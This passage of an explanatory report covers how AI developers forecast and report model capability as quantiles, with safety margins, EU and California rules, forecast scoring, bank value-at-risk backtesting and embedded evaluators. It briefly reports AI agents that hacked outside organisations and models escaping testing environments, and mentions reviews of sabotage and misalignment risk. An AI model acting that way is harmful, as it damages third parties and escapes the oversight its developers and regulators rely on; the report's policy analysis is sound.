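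An error of 181 is tolerable over thousands of forecasts. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility, where the usual approach failed to cover Fannie Mae's swings in the 2008 financial crisis but the adaptive one maintained its coverage. They also replayed the 2020 US presidential election across about 3,000 counties, ordered by time zone. Coverage with a fixed level fell sharply whenever the count moved to a new time zone, but stayed close to 90% with the adaptive level.

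AI developers have far fewer outcomes to learn from. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* charts METR's estimates up to April 2026 for 26 models from several companies. With these settings, the method would need 3,620 forecasts to guarantee coverage within five percentage points of 90%, which would take a developer that released four models a year about 900 years.

The guarantee describes the worst case, so the method might work sooner, but it would still be slow. The overconfident developer from earlier assumes a log standard deviation of 0.4 when 0.8 is right, so 26% of outcomes exceed its 0.9 quantiles. If outcomes exceeded five of its first twenty forecasts, the method would have raised the level only from 0.9 to 0.915. The developer would need a level of 0.995 to get 90% coverage from such a narrow distribution.

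Larger steps can push the level above 1. With γ = 0.2, a single exceedance would raise it from 0.9 to 1.08, and the developer would have to report an infinite time horizon for its next four models.

The guarantee also applies only to average coverage over the whole sequence. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as weaker than the usual guarantee. A developer could achieve 90% coverage on ninety minor updates and ten important models while missing on all ten important ones. Forecasting dozens of benchmarks at once would provide outcomes faster, but the guarantee would then apply to the whole collection and not to the weapons test that a regulator cares about. Gibbs and Candès also assume that each outcome is known before the next forecast, and they leave delayed outcomes as an open problem. With forecasts made twenty months ahead, several models might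 come out before the developer learned whether the first forecast was too low.

### The price of worst-case caution

Scarf's rule attracts the most criticism of these methods. Das and colleagues quote Wang, Glynn and Ye, who object that its worst case is often unrealistic and that a decision designed for it may do badly in more likely situations. One such worst case is that a model's time horizon can only be 9.4 hours or 52.9, which nobody believes. At a ratio of 99, a developer following the rule would report 78 hours for a model whose median is ten, although its own lognormal forecast gives only a 0.5% chance of exceeding 78. The extra safeguards would burden users, and people might start to ignore a developer that kept overstating capability this much.

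Das and colleagues reply that the figure matters, not the strange distribution behind it, and that the figure is also right for a smooth heavy-tailed curve. In their tests, mixing a small amount of that kind of curve into familiar distributions was enough to give the cautious figure a lower loss than the original quantile at very high quantile levels.

The reply is weaker at less extreme ratios, partly because the comparison uses the heavy-tailed curve for which Scarf's cautious figure is ideal. Suppose the developer thinks the true distribution is either normal or that heavy-tailed curve. At a ratio of 99, Scarf's figure has a lower expected loss than the normal quantile only if the heavy-tailed curve has at least a 46% chance of being right. At a ratio of 999, a 20% chance is enough. At a ratio of 9, the two figures are so close that the choice hardly matters.

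More information about the tail makes worst-case rules less extreme. In one of Das and colleagues' examples, demand is lognormal with a mean and standard deviation of 50, and the best order at a level of 0.99998 is 1,080. Scarf's rule gives about 5,640, but a similar rule that uses the mean and the average fifth power of demand gives 1,390. However, a developer is very unlikely to know the average fifth power of its next model's time horizon without knowing the distribution.

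A developer that can't defend any one distribution can publish the same quantile under each model it takes seriously. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty* describes a precedent, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which collected 23 quantiles from every modelling team and compared three ways of combining them. One of the three discarded the two outermost values before averaging. That would be risky with only a handful of AI forecasts, because a discarded value might be the only one that allows for faster growth.

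For a model that manages ten hours today, the developer could say that next year's 0.9 quantile is 62 hours on the slower trend, 191 on the faster one, and 154 if the two are equally likely. The range from 62 to 191 isn't a confidence interval, and the truth could easily fall outside it. But with a cost ratio of 9, a tier at 50 hours calls for stronger safeguards on either trend, and a tier at 200 hours on neither. For a tier at 100 hours, the answer depends on the weights given to the two trends. The chance of crossing it is 51% on the faster trend and 1.3% on the slower one, so the safeguards are worth applying if the faster trend has more than about an 18% chance of continuing.

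## Safety margins and reporting rules

After a developer settles on a predictive distribution for its next model, it still has to report it in a form that regulators accept. The most detailed requirements are in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Independent experts wrote this voluntary code, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies that build the most advanced models, and three of the chapter's measures deal with uncertain estimates.

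Under Measure 1.1, each developer estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other developers. The developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

Under Measure 3.4, the developer estimates the probability and severity of harm. It can report the estimate as a probability distribution, a matrix that pairs a range of percentages with a range of damages in euros, or just a word such as "moderate".

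Under Measure 4.1, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the model with its risk tiers and adding a safety margin. The margin must account for uncertainty, and the code's examples include under-elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments.

None of these measures specifies a quantile level or a cost ratio. The margin only has to be "appropriate", so one developer could base its decision on the 0.8 quantile and another on the 0.99. The first would treat a missed danger as four times as bad as a false alarm, and the second as 99 times as bad.

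The permitted formats for harm also differ in how much a reader can learn from them. Expected harm depends on the mean probability, which a matrix doesn't give. If a developer reports a probability of 1–5% and damage of €1–10 billion, the expected harm could be from €10 million to €500 million. A label such as "moderate" gives the reader even less information. A probability distribution would let readers calculate the mean, but the code lets the developer choose the format.

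### Dates for the next tier

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer might write under Measure 1.1. It is a template for an imaginary company, and METR cautions that it may not match METR's own view of an ideal framework. For cyberattacks, the template leaves blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the time until a model exceeds the company's current highest tier. It also leaves blanks for the justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty.

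The cautious date is an early one, so a developer with a cost ratio of 9 would report the 0.1 quantile.

The template defines some of its tiers by time horizon. Its cyberattack tier begins where a model succeeds half the time at challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. Suppose a developer sets a similar tier at 40 hours, and its current model has a 50% time horizon of ten hours, two doublings below the tier. The developer expects steady doublings but is unsure of the pace, with a median doubling time of seven months and a log standard deviation of 0.6. It would fill in METR's three blanks with 6.5, 14 and 30 months.

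If the developer needs nine months to prepare the safeguards for that tier, a plan based on the median would let it wait another five months before starting. A plan based on the 0.1 quantile would have it start at once, and the safeguards might still be late.

The developer could also get the early date from its capability forecasts. As long as its best model never gets worse, the developer will have reached the tier by a given month if and only if its best horizon that month is at least 40 hours. The 0.1 quantile of the arrival time is therefore the month when the 0.9 quantile of the horizon reaches 40 hours, here 6.5 months from now. A developer that reported the 0.9 quantile for both would be cautious about the horizon but very incautious about the arrival date.

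A range of dates is hard to use unless the developer says how likely the true date is to fall inside it. In the example, "6.5 to 30 months" is an 80% range and "9 to 21 months" is a 50% range, and both describe the same beliefs. A reader who planned around the earliest date would have a one-in-ten chance of being too late with the first range and a one-in-four chance with the second. Under the code, developers estimate when they "reasonably foresee" exceeding the tier, but that wording doesn't set a probability, because people can reasonably foresee events with only a one-in-ten chance of happening.

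### Dates that developers have announced

An announced date may be a goal instead of a forecast. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Companies expect to miss some of their goals and beat others, so the date alone is not a median or any other known quantile.

The table shows how much this matters when choosing a cautious planning date. It assumes that the arrival time, counted from December 2026, is lognormal with a log standard deviation of 0.6.

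| What March 2028 might be | Median arrival | 0.1 quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 quantile (an ambitious goal) | End of 2028 | November 2027 |
| Median | March 2028 | July 2027 |
| 0.8 quantile (a goal the company expects to beat) | September 2027 | April 2027 |

The goal also describes a research system, whereas Measure 1.1 concerns risk tiers. To turn the goal into the estimate the code requires, OpenAI would have to say which of its tiers such a system would reach and how likely the system is to arrive by then.

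The Frontier Safety Roadmap from Anthropic (2026) sets goals for the company's safety work. One goal, which the company reported meeting in April 2026, was to launch research projects on unusually strong security. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments. The policy's table of capability thresholds gives no dates for reaching them, so readers can't tell from it how soon Anthropic expects to need the matching safeguards.

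OpenAI's separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU code. Signatories have to give the full, unredacted version to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The AI Office may therefore see estimates that the public never does, and the same applies to Google. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, among the public documents it compares with the code.

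Public frameworks have tended to be vague about much more than dates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Many elements were missing or under-specified, though low scores may be natural in such a young field, according to the study.

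### What a safety margin has to cover

The code lists three kinds of uncertainty for the margin under Measure 4.1. A model may become more capable after the developer has assessed it, the assessment may be wrong, and people may get around the safeguards. The developer must detail its margins in a report to the AI Office before it releases the model.

A quantile can provide part of this margin. In the running example, the median is ten hours and the 0.9 quantile is 27.9 hours, so comparing the quantile instead of the median with a tier gives a 2.8-fold margin. But that margin only covers the uncertainty the developer included in its distribution. If the distribution came from resampling test results, the margin doesn't cover under-elicitation.

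Suppose the tier begins at 40 hours, and experiments with larger budgets suggest that the model can manage horizons 1.5 times as long as the tests showed. Correcting for this raises the 0.9 quantile from 27.9 hours to 41.8, which is above 40 hours, and raises the chance that the model has reached the tier from 4% to 11%. For a developer with a cost ratio of 9, the cut-off is 10%, so the correction changes its decision.

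The developer could also estimate the correction from its record, by checking how far its earlier estimates rose after better testing. That would follow the code's suggestion to consider the accuracy of past assessments. But if the earlier estimates were too low because of under-elicitation, one correction covers both. Multiplying by 1.5 for past errors and again by 1.5 for under-elicitation would correct twice for the same problem and raise the 0.9 quantile to 62.7 hours.

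Developers have found margins hard to quantify. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer, measured by how much the company scales up its models. In an October 2024 entry in its policy update log, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on past observations and rough predictions instead. The company thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities improved smoothly, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

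### Counting the same uncertainty twice

A developer can add a margin by raising its estimate or by lowering the threshold that triggers safeguards. Let m be the median, σ the log standard deviation and T the tier. With a lognormal distribution, the 0.9 quantile is above the tier when

m × e^(1.28σ) > T

Dividing both sides by the same factor gives

m > T × e^(−1.28σ)

So comparing the 0.9 quantile with the tier always leads to the same decision as comparing the median with a suitably lower threshold. In the running example, the 0.9 quantile is 2.8 times the median, so a 40-hour tier becomes a threshold of 14.3 hours for the median. The 0.9 quantile of 27.9 hours is below 40 and the median of 10 hours is below 14.3, so neither comparison calls for the tier's safeguards.

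A developer that did both would compare 27.9 hours with 14.3 and apply the safeguards.

| Figure compared | Threshold | Apply safeguards? | Chance of being past 40 hours that triggers them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 10 hours | 40 hours | No | 50% |
| 0.9 quantile, 27.9 hours | 40 hours | No | 10% |
| Median, 10 hours | 14.3 hours | No | 10% |
| 0.9 quantile, 27.9 hours | 14.3 hours | Yes | 0.5% |

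The rule in the last row is right for someone who thinks a miss is about 190 times as bad as a false alarm. For a developer who thinks a miss is 9 times as bad, a 4% chance that the model is past the tier is too low to justify the safeguards, and applying them has about two and a half times the expected loss of withholding them.

This mistake is easy to make when one team produces the estimates and another sets the tiers. To be safe, the forecasters report a high quantile and the policy staff set the tier low, without either group knowing what the other has done. A reader of METR's template can't tell from the number alone whether serious danger begins at eight hours or whether eight hours was set below that point to leave a margin.

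Raising the estimate is usually better than lowering the threshold, because the correct reduction in the threshold depends on how uncertain the developer is about each model. The threshold for the median should be 24 hours if the log standard deviation is 0.4, but 8.6 hours if it is 1.2. A fixed threshold of 14.3 hours would be too strict for a well-tested model and too lax for a poorly tested one.

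Two margins can be justified if they cover different uncertainties. For example, the developer may also be unsure where the danger begins. Suppose 40 hours is only its median for that point, with a log standard deviation of 0.6, and this uncertainty is independent of its uncertainty about the model. The combined log standard deviation is

√(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0

The 0.9 margin is then a factor of 3.6, which raises the estimate from ten hours to 36. This is still below the dangerous level of 40 hours, which the model has an 8% chance of exceeding. If the developer took a separate 0.9 margin for each uncertainty, it would multiply the ten-hour estimate by both 2.8 and 2.2, get about 60 hours and apply the safeguards. The same compounding inflates a risk estimate when assessors choose a cautious value for every factor.

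### Treating a model as past a tier

Several companies have applied stronger safeguards without being sure that a model needed them. According to METR's template, the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think each determined that their model might have reached the company's threshold for biological risk, and added the corresponding protections.

These were in effect threshold decisions, so the probability at which each developer acted puts a lower limit on its cost ratio. A developer that acted at a probability of 30% must have had a ratio of at least 2.3, and one that acted at 2% must have had one of at least 49. Someone who knows only that a decision was precautionary can't tell these cases apart.

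METR's template then uses the three decisions to define its own tier. It treats a model with similar scores on biology tests as having reached the tier unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study of how much AI helps people, shows otherwise. The tier therefore already includes the original developers' doubt about whether such scores mean real danger. A developer that used this definition could reasonably add a margin for noise in its own model's scores, but adding another for doubt about what the scores mean would count that doubt twice.

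In February 2026, however, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research. It wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Its policy at the time required a written case about the risks of misaligned models once a model crossed the threshold. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

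Both parts of that decision can be right at the same probability. A report is a small burden compared with heavy security measures, so it is worth writing at a much lower probability. If omitting a needed report is 50 times as costly as writing an unneeded one, the company should write it whenever the probability is above about 2%. Each safeguard has its own cost ratio, so a single yes-or-no answer about the tier may be too crude for all of them.

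Anthropic's current threshold for automated research doesn't specify the required probability either. A doubling of progress can trigger it, but the company only has to "expect" the doubling and find it "plausible" that automation is largely responsible. "Expect" suggests a probability above one half, while "plausible" can mean a much lower one. Two people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about whether the model had met the threshold.

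### California's law and EU enforcement

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Anthropic, a main requirement of the law is that developers of the most advanced models publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for both the California law and the EU code.

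A duty to explain a method does not require a developer to use a particular one. A developer could state in its framework that it compares the 0.9 quantile of capability with each tier, and explain why it chose that level. It could also describe its tests at length but say only that it judges the results cautiously, so readers could not reproduce its decisions.

The EU now has stronger powers to ask for such details. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to models, require safeguards and have a model withdrawn. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (the law firm WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A separate proposal to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems does not directly affect these powers (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

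The Office prefers to begin with technical discussions. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says it may use the new powers if those discussions are not enough. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August, with extra questions for the developers of the most advanced models. In such a request, the Office could ask a developer which quantile it compares with a tier and which uncertainties its margin covers, even though the code doesn't prescribe either.

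By October the EU was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It is uncertain whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how they had changed their risk assessments after the incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The answers are directly relevant to safety margins, because an incident that a developer had thought very unlikely is evidence about the accuracy of its past assessments.

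Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories want the Commission to follow its requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They add that the code's most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and call on the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results independently.

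## Checking a reported quantile, and the incentive to shade it

A regulator can't verify a 0.9 quantile from a single outcome. If a developer publishes 27.9 hours and the model achieves 40, the developer may just have been unlucky, so the regulator needs a series of forecasts and a way to score them.

The simplest score is coverage, the share of outcomes at or below the published quantile. For honest 0.9 quantiles, it should approach 90%. But a developer could reach 90% without knowing anything about its models, by publishing 1,000 hours for nine out of ten and zero for the tenth. This trick scores badly on average pinball loss. If every model's horizon follows the running example's distribution and understatement is penalized nine times as heavily as overstatement, the trick has an average loss of about 900, compared with 29.6 for publishing 27.9 hours every time.

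Pinball loss can also rank two forecasters. Suppose four models turn out to have horizons of 6, 9, 14 and 40 hours. A developer that published 27.9 hours each time has an average loss of 40.9, and one that published 10 hours has an average loss of 77.8. Without the 40-hour model, the averages would have been 18.2 and 13.7, and the second developer would have ranked first. Because one surprise can decide the ranking, Ziegel pairs the comparison with a test of whether the difference in average loss could be due to chance. In the running example, reporting the 0.9 quantile gives an average loss 25 lower than reporting the median, but after twenty forecasts the standard error of that difference is still about 14.

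### Declaring the level first

Neither score works unless the developer declares the quantile level beforehand. If the developer publishes "ten hours" without a level and the model manages thirty, the developer can say that ten was a median, or that it was more worried about overstating capability than understating it. If the model manages only four, the developer can say that ten was a cautious upper figure.

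Choosing the score after seeing the results is just as bad, because the choice can decide who wins. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price by three forecasters. A statistician who knows how the price is generated forecasts its true mean each day, an optimist always forecasts 5, and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The statistician wins on squared error, the pessimist wins on absolute error and percentage error, and the optimist wins when errors are divided by the forecast instead of the outcome.

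An AI developer also has to specify the test suite, the success rate, the token budget and the test date in advance. Otherwise it could publish a quantile for the 50% time horizon, see the model exceed it, and point to the much shorter 80% horizon instead.

### What twenty forecasts can show

Suppose a developer declares a level of 0.95 and a regulator rejects its forecasts if three or more of the first twenty outcomes exceed them. An honest developer expects one exceedance and has about a 7.5% chance of being rejected. A developer that reports 0.90 quantiles instead expects two and has only about a 32% chance of being rejected. In the running example, that developer would publish 27.9 hours when it should publish 37.3.

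The next table shows how the test improves with more forecasts, if the outcomes are independent.

| Forecasts | Reject at | Honest developer fails | Developer at 0.90 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 exceedances | 7.5% | 32% |
| 100 | 9 exceedances | 6% | 68% |
| 250 | 19 exceedances | 5% | 92% |

At four models a year, collecting even twenty forecasts takes five years. A test that short is better at catching large errors than small ones. The overconfident developer from earlier assumes a log standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 0.8, so about 21% of outcomes would exceed its 0.95 quantiles, and it would fail the twenty-forecast test about four times in five.

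The assumption that forecasts miss independently is probably too strong for AI. If a developer makes several forecasts twenty months ahead, a single acceleration in the trend can make them all miss, so the misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

The test can't catch overstatement, because an honest developer has a 36% chance of getting through twenty forecasts without an exceedance. A clean record therefore doesn't show that a developer's figures were too high. An honest developer's chance of a clean record falls below 5% only once there are at least 59 forecasts.

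### Capability that nobody observes

These calculations assume that the regulator eventually learns each model's true horizon. In practice, it learns only the horizon that testers managed to elicit, which can be lower than the true one but not higher. The record therefore misses some cases where the true horizon exceeded the reported quantile.

Weak testing would help the developer that declares 0.95 but publishes 27.9 hours. If testers elicit only two-thirds of each model's horizon, a model's true horizon must exceed about 42 hours before its measured horizon exceeds the published figure. Only 3.7% of models meet that condition, fewer than the 5% expected with an honest forecast and full elicitation. The developer's chance of failing the twenty-forecast test therefore falls from 32% to under 4%. Since developers run many of these tests themselves, a developer could publish a low forecast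 and then confirm it with a weak test.

One remedy is to forecast the result of a specific test, with a stated budget and an outside tester. Anyone can check that forecast, but the test may not show what a determined attacker could get from the model. Another is to retest old models with better tools and correct the record. This would reveal some cases where capability exceeded the reported quantile, but years late. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that a system's capabilities depend on the prompts and tools used with it. People will keep improving these, so the record would never be final.

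### Forecasts that change what happens

Publishing a capability forecast can change the capability, and there may then be no figure the developer can publish that will be accurate. Suppose a developer has promised to scale back training whenever the 0.9 quantile it publishes is above a twenty-hour tier, and that scaling back shortens the model's likely horizon by 30%. If it publishes 27.9 hours, it scales back, and the true 0.9 quantile becomes 19.5 hours. If it publishes 19.5 hours, it trains as planned, and the true quantile is 27.9 hours.

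The developer can publish two conditional forecasts instead, 27.9 hours with the planned training run and 19.5 with the smaller one. The regulator can then score the forecast for whichever run takes place. But it can never score a forecast alarming enough to stop the training run it assumes.

A high forecast can also be self-fulfilling if it attracts investment that pays for a larger training run. Safeguards are less of a problem for scoring capability forecasts than for scoring harm forecasts. Filters on a model's answers don't change its horizon if evaluators test it with the filters off, but they do change the probability of harm. A developer that forecasts a high risk, adds safeguards and then sees no harm may therefore have been right.

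### What a developer gains by shading

A developer whose honest 0.9 quantile is 27.9 hours could publish 19.9 hours instead to avoid the safeguards required at 20 hours. That figure is really its 0.81 quantile, so the chance that capability turns out to exceed the published figure rises from 10% to 19.5%. The developer gets an immediate, certain saving in exchange for less than ten percentage points of added risk of embarrassment later.

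A regulator could fine the developer for each exceedance, but such fines are a poor deterrent to this shading. To work, the fine would have to be more than about ten times the cost of the safeguards. An honest developer has an exceedance one time in ten, so it would expect to pay slightly more in fines than the safeguards cost. If testers elicit only two-thirds of the horizon, the fine would have to be about twenty times the cost of the safeguards.

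Overall coverage would barely reveal the shading either. If only one forecast in ten is close enough to a tier to be worth shading, the average exceedance rate rises from 10% to about 11%. A regulator would do better to examine the forecasts near tiers separately and check whether suspiciously many published figures fall just below a tier.

Developers also have reasons to overstate capability, since a company that is raising capital or selling subscriptions benefits if people expect its next model to be very capable. It might give investors a high figure and regulators a low one, and if it didn't have to state which quantile each figure was, it could defend both as honest summaries of one distribution. Requiring the company to register one distribution for each model, and to base every public estimate on that distribution, would make this harder.

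### How bank supervisors test a quantile

Banks have faced a similar test since the late 1990s. Each day, a bank with a large trading business calculates its value at risk, here the loss it should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Supervisors use the bank's own risk model to set its capital requirement, the amount of its owners' money it must have available to absorb losses. A bank that understates its risk can therefore hold less capital.

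The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) tells national supervisors how to check these figures. Every quarter, they count how many of the past roughly 250 trading days had a loss greater than the value at risk. An accurate model should have two or three of these exceptions. The supervisor then multiplies the bank's risk figure by a number that rises with the count. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version that took effect in 2023, keeps the same boundaries for the number of exceptions but uses smaller multipliers.

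| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier, current rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow (now amber) | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 7 | Yellow (now amber) | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 9 | Yellow (now amber) | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The increases partly correct the bank's figure. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the figure covers only 98% of days. For a normal distribution, the 0.99 quantile is about 1.14 times the 0.98 quantile, so raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.4 roughly restores the intended 99% coverage.

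Even 250 outcomes leave a lot of room for error. At a cut-off of five exceptions, an accurate model fails 10.8% of the time, and a model that covers only 98% of days passes 43.9% of the time. Lopez (1999), in *Regulatory Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models*, warned that such tests can often pass inaccurate models. The Basel Committee chose three zones instead of a single cut-off because it knew this. In the yellow zone, the bank has to show that its model is sound, and the supervisor can waive the increase if the bank was merely unlucky.

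### What the banks reported

The test penalises only understatement, so one might expect banks to overstate their risk, and at first they did. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, studied six large US banks from 1998 to early 2000. Their results add up to 16 exceptions in 3,640 daily forecasts, against an expected 36 or so. Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, found only two exceptions in 7,354 days at the six largest Canadian banks, against an expected 74.

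Fear of penalties is only one explanation, though a higher figure also requires a bank to hold more capital. Berkowitz and O'Brien point out that the banks counted fee income in their profits but not in their forecasts, which made exceptions rarer. Some banks also added up separate quantiles for currencies, interest rates and other risks, as if the worst days for each would coincide. Berkowitz and O'Brien think the one-sided test may also have encouraged caution, and Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, lists the supervisors' asymmetric penalties as a further cause.

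The banks' figures were cautious on average but failed badly in a crisis. Of the 16 exceptions at the US banks, 14 came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted and a large hedge fund nearly collapsed. A simple statistical model based only on each bank's past profits and losses generally gave lower figures and adjusted faster when markets became volatile. The same thing happened on a larger scale a decade later. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found that five large US banks had almost no exceptions before the financial crisis and far too many during it. Yet over the whole period, four of the five had exception rates consistent with 1%.

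Pooling results across banks can hide failures too. Chen and Zheng (2010) counted 47 exceptions at five Canadian banks during the crisis, close to the expected 43, but 42 of the 47 came from two banks.

Some of the understatement may have been deliberate. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined large banks in the US, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. Banks short of capital had the most to gain from reporting a low risk figure.

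A bank whose capital has fallen might simply have a bad model, so Begley and colleagues looked at the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank in the green zone has a strong reason to avoid a fifth exception, while one that has just entered the yellow zone already bears much of the cost. Banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just inside the green zone. Model quality is unlikely to change that sharply between four exceptions and five.

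So banks were too cautious when caution cost them little and not cautious enough when it cost them a lot. If AI developers behave the same way, they will publish wide margins for models far from any tier, but shade the figure when safeguards would delay a release and a rival is about to release a better model.

### Borrowing the Basel rules

Several of the rules would work for AI developers with little change. A bank has to document and explain every exception. If it can't produce a loss or a value at risk for some day, that day counts as an exception, so a bank gains nothing by losing the data. A regulator could likewise record an exceedance for a developer that skipped a forecast or the follow-up test. Banks also count exceptions twice, once with their actual results and once with the results they would have had without trading that day, and supervisors use the higher count. A regulator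 could similarly count a developer's exceedances on a standard test and on one with a much larger token budget.

For twenty forecasts at level 0.95, the Basel formula for other sample sizes starts the yellow zone at three exceedances, the same cut-off as in the earlier test, and the red zone at six. A developer whose true level was 0.90 would have about a 1% chance of reaching the red zone.

The regulator could also correct the developer's figures instead of fining it. Three exceedances in twenty suggest a true level of about 0.85. In the running example, the 0.95 quantile is 1.6 times the 0.85 quantile, so the regulator could multiply the developer's next figures by 1.6 before comparing them with a tier. The correction would be rough, because three exceedances are weak evidence, but it would harm an honest, unlucky developer less than a large fine would.

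A developer has fewer outcomes to test its forecasts against than a bank, which gets 250 a year. The original capital rules used a ten-day loss, but banks test one-day forecasts, partly because their holdings change too much in ten days for a fair comparison. A developer could likewise test its method on shorter forecasts, such as next month's scores for a model still in training. That would give it many more outcomes, but little evidence about its twenty-month forecasts.

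Bank losses are also much easier to observe than capabilities. Banks have some discretion over when to record a loss on assets that rarely trade, but a large loss is hard to hide for long. A developer that never tests thoroughly for a capability may never find out that its estimate was wrong.

### Evaluators inside the company

If outcomes are too few and too uncertain to check a reported quantile, outsiders can examine how the developer arrived at it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), and Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. The company can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).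 OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR and three other groups. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

An evaluator with this access could detect shading before any outcome is known. If the company plans internally for a forty-hour model but publishes a 0.9 quantile of 19.9 hours, the evaluator doesn't need to wait for twenty releases to see the discrepancy. The evaluator could also check whether testers used a realistic budget, and could score forecasts for models that the company never releases. These checks wouldn't help if the company's staff sincerely believed a distribution that was too narrow, unless the evaluator was a better forecaster.

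METR's recent work shows what such reviews can add. In May 2026, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its first Risk Report along the lines METR's updated review anticipated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A count of exceedances could not have raised that doubt, because no later event will settle whether the models had crossed the threshold.

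The terms of access have improved quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. In the assessment of research acceleration that followed, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can therefore see that evidence is missing, but they still have to rely on METR's account of what it shows. A contract for checking a reported quantile could bar the company from redacting the level, the published figure or the number of past exceedances, none of which would help a competitor build a better model.

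Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. SE Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is the strongest, because a bank supervisor can raise a bank's capital requirement, whereas an embedded evaluator who finds a shaded quantile can only publish that finding.

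Funding is also a problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to provide a second team of embedded evaluators, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about the evaluators' independence and the science behind their tests. A regulator with its own powers, such as the EU's AI Office, could address part of this by requiring developers to lodge each forecast and its level with the regulator before testing begins. The record would then survive even if a company ended an evaluator's access.
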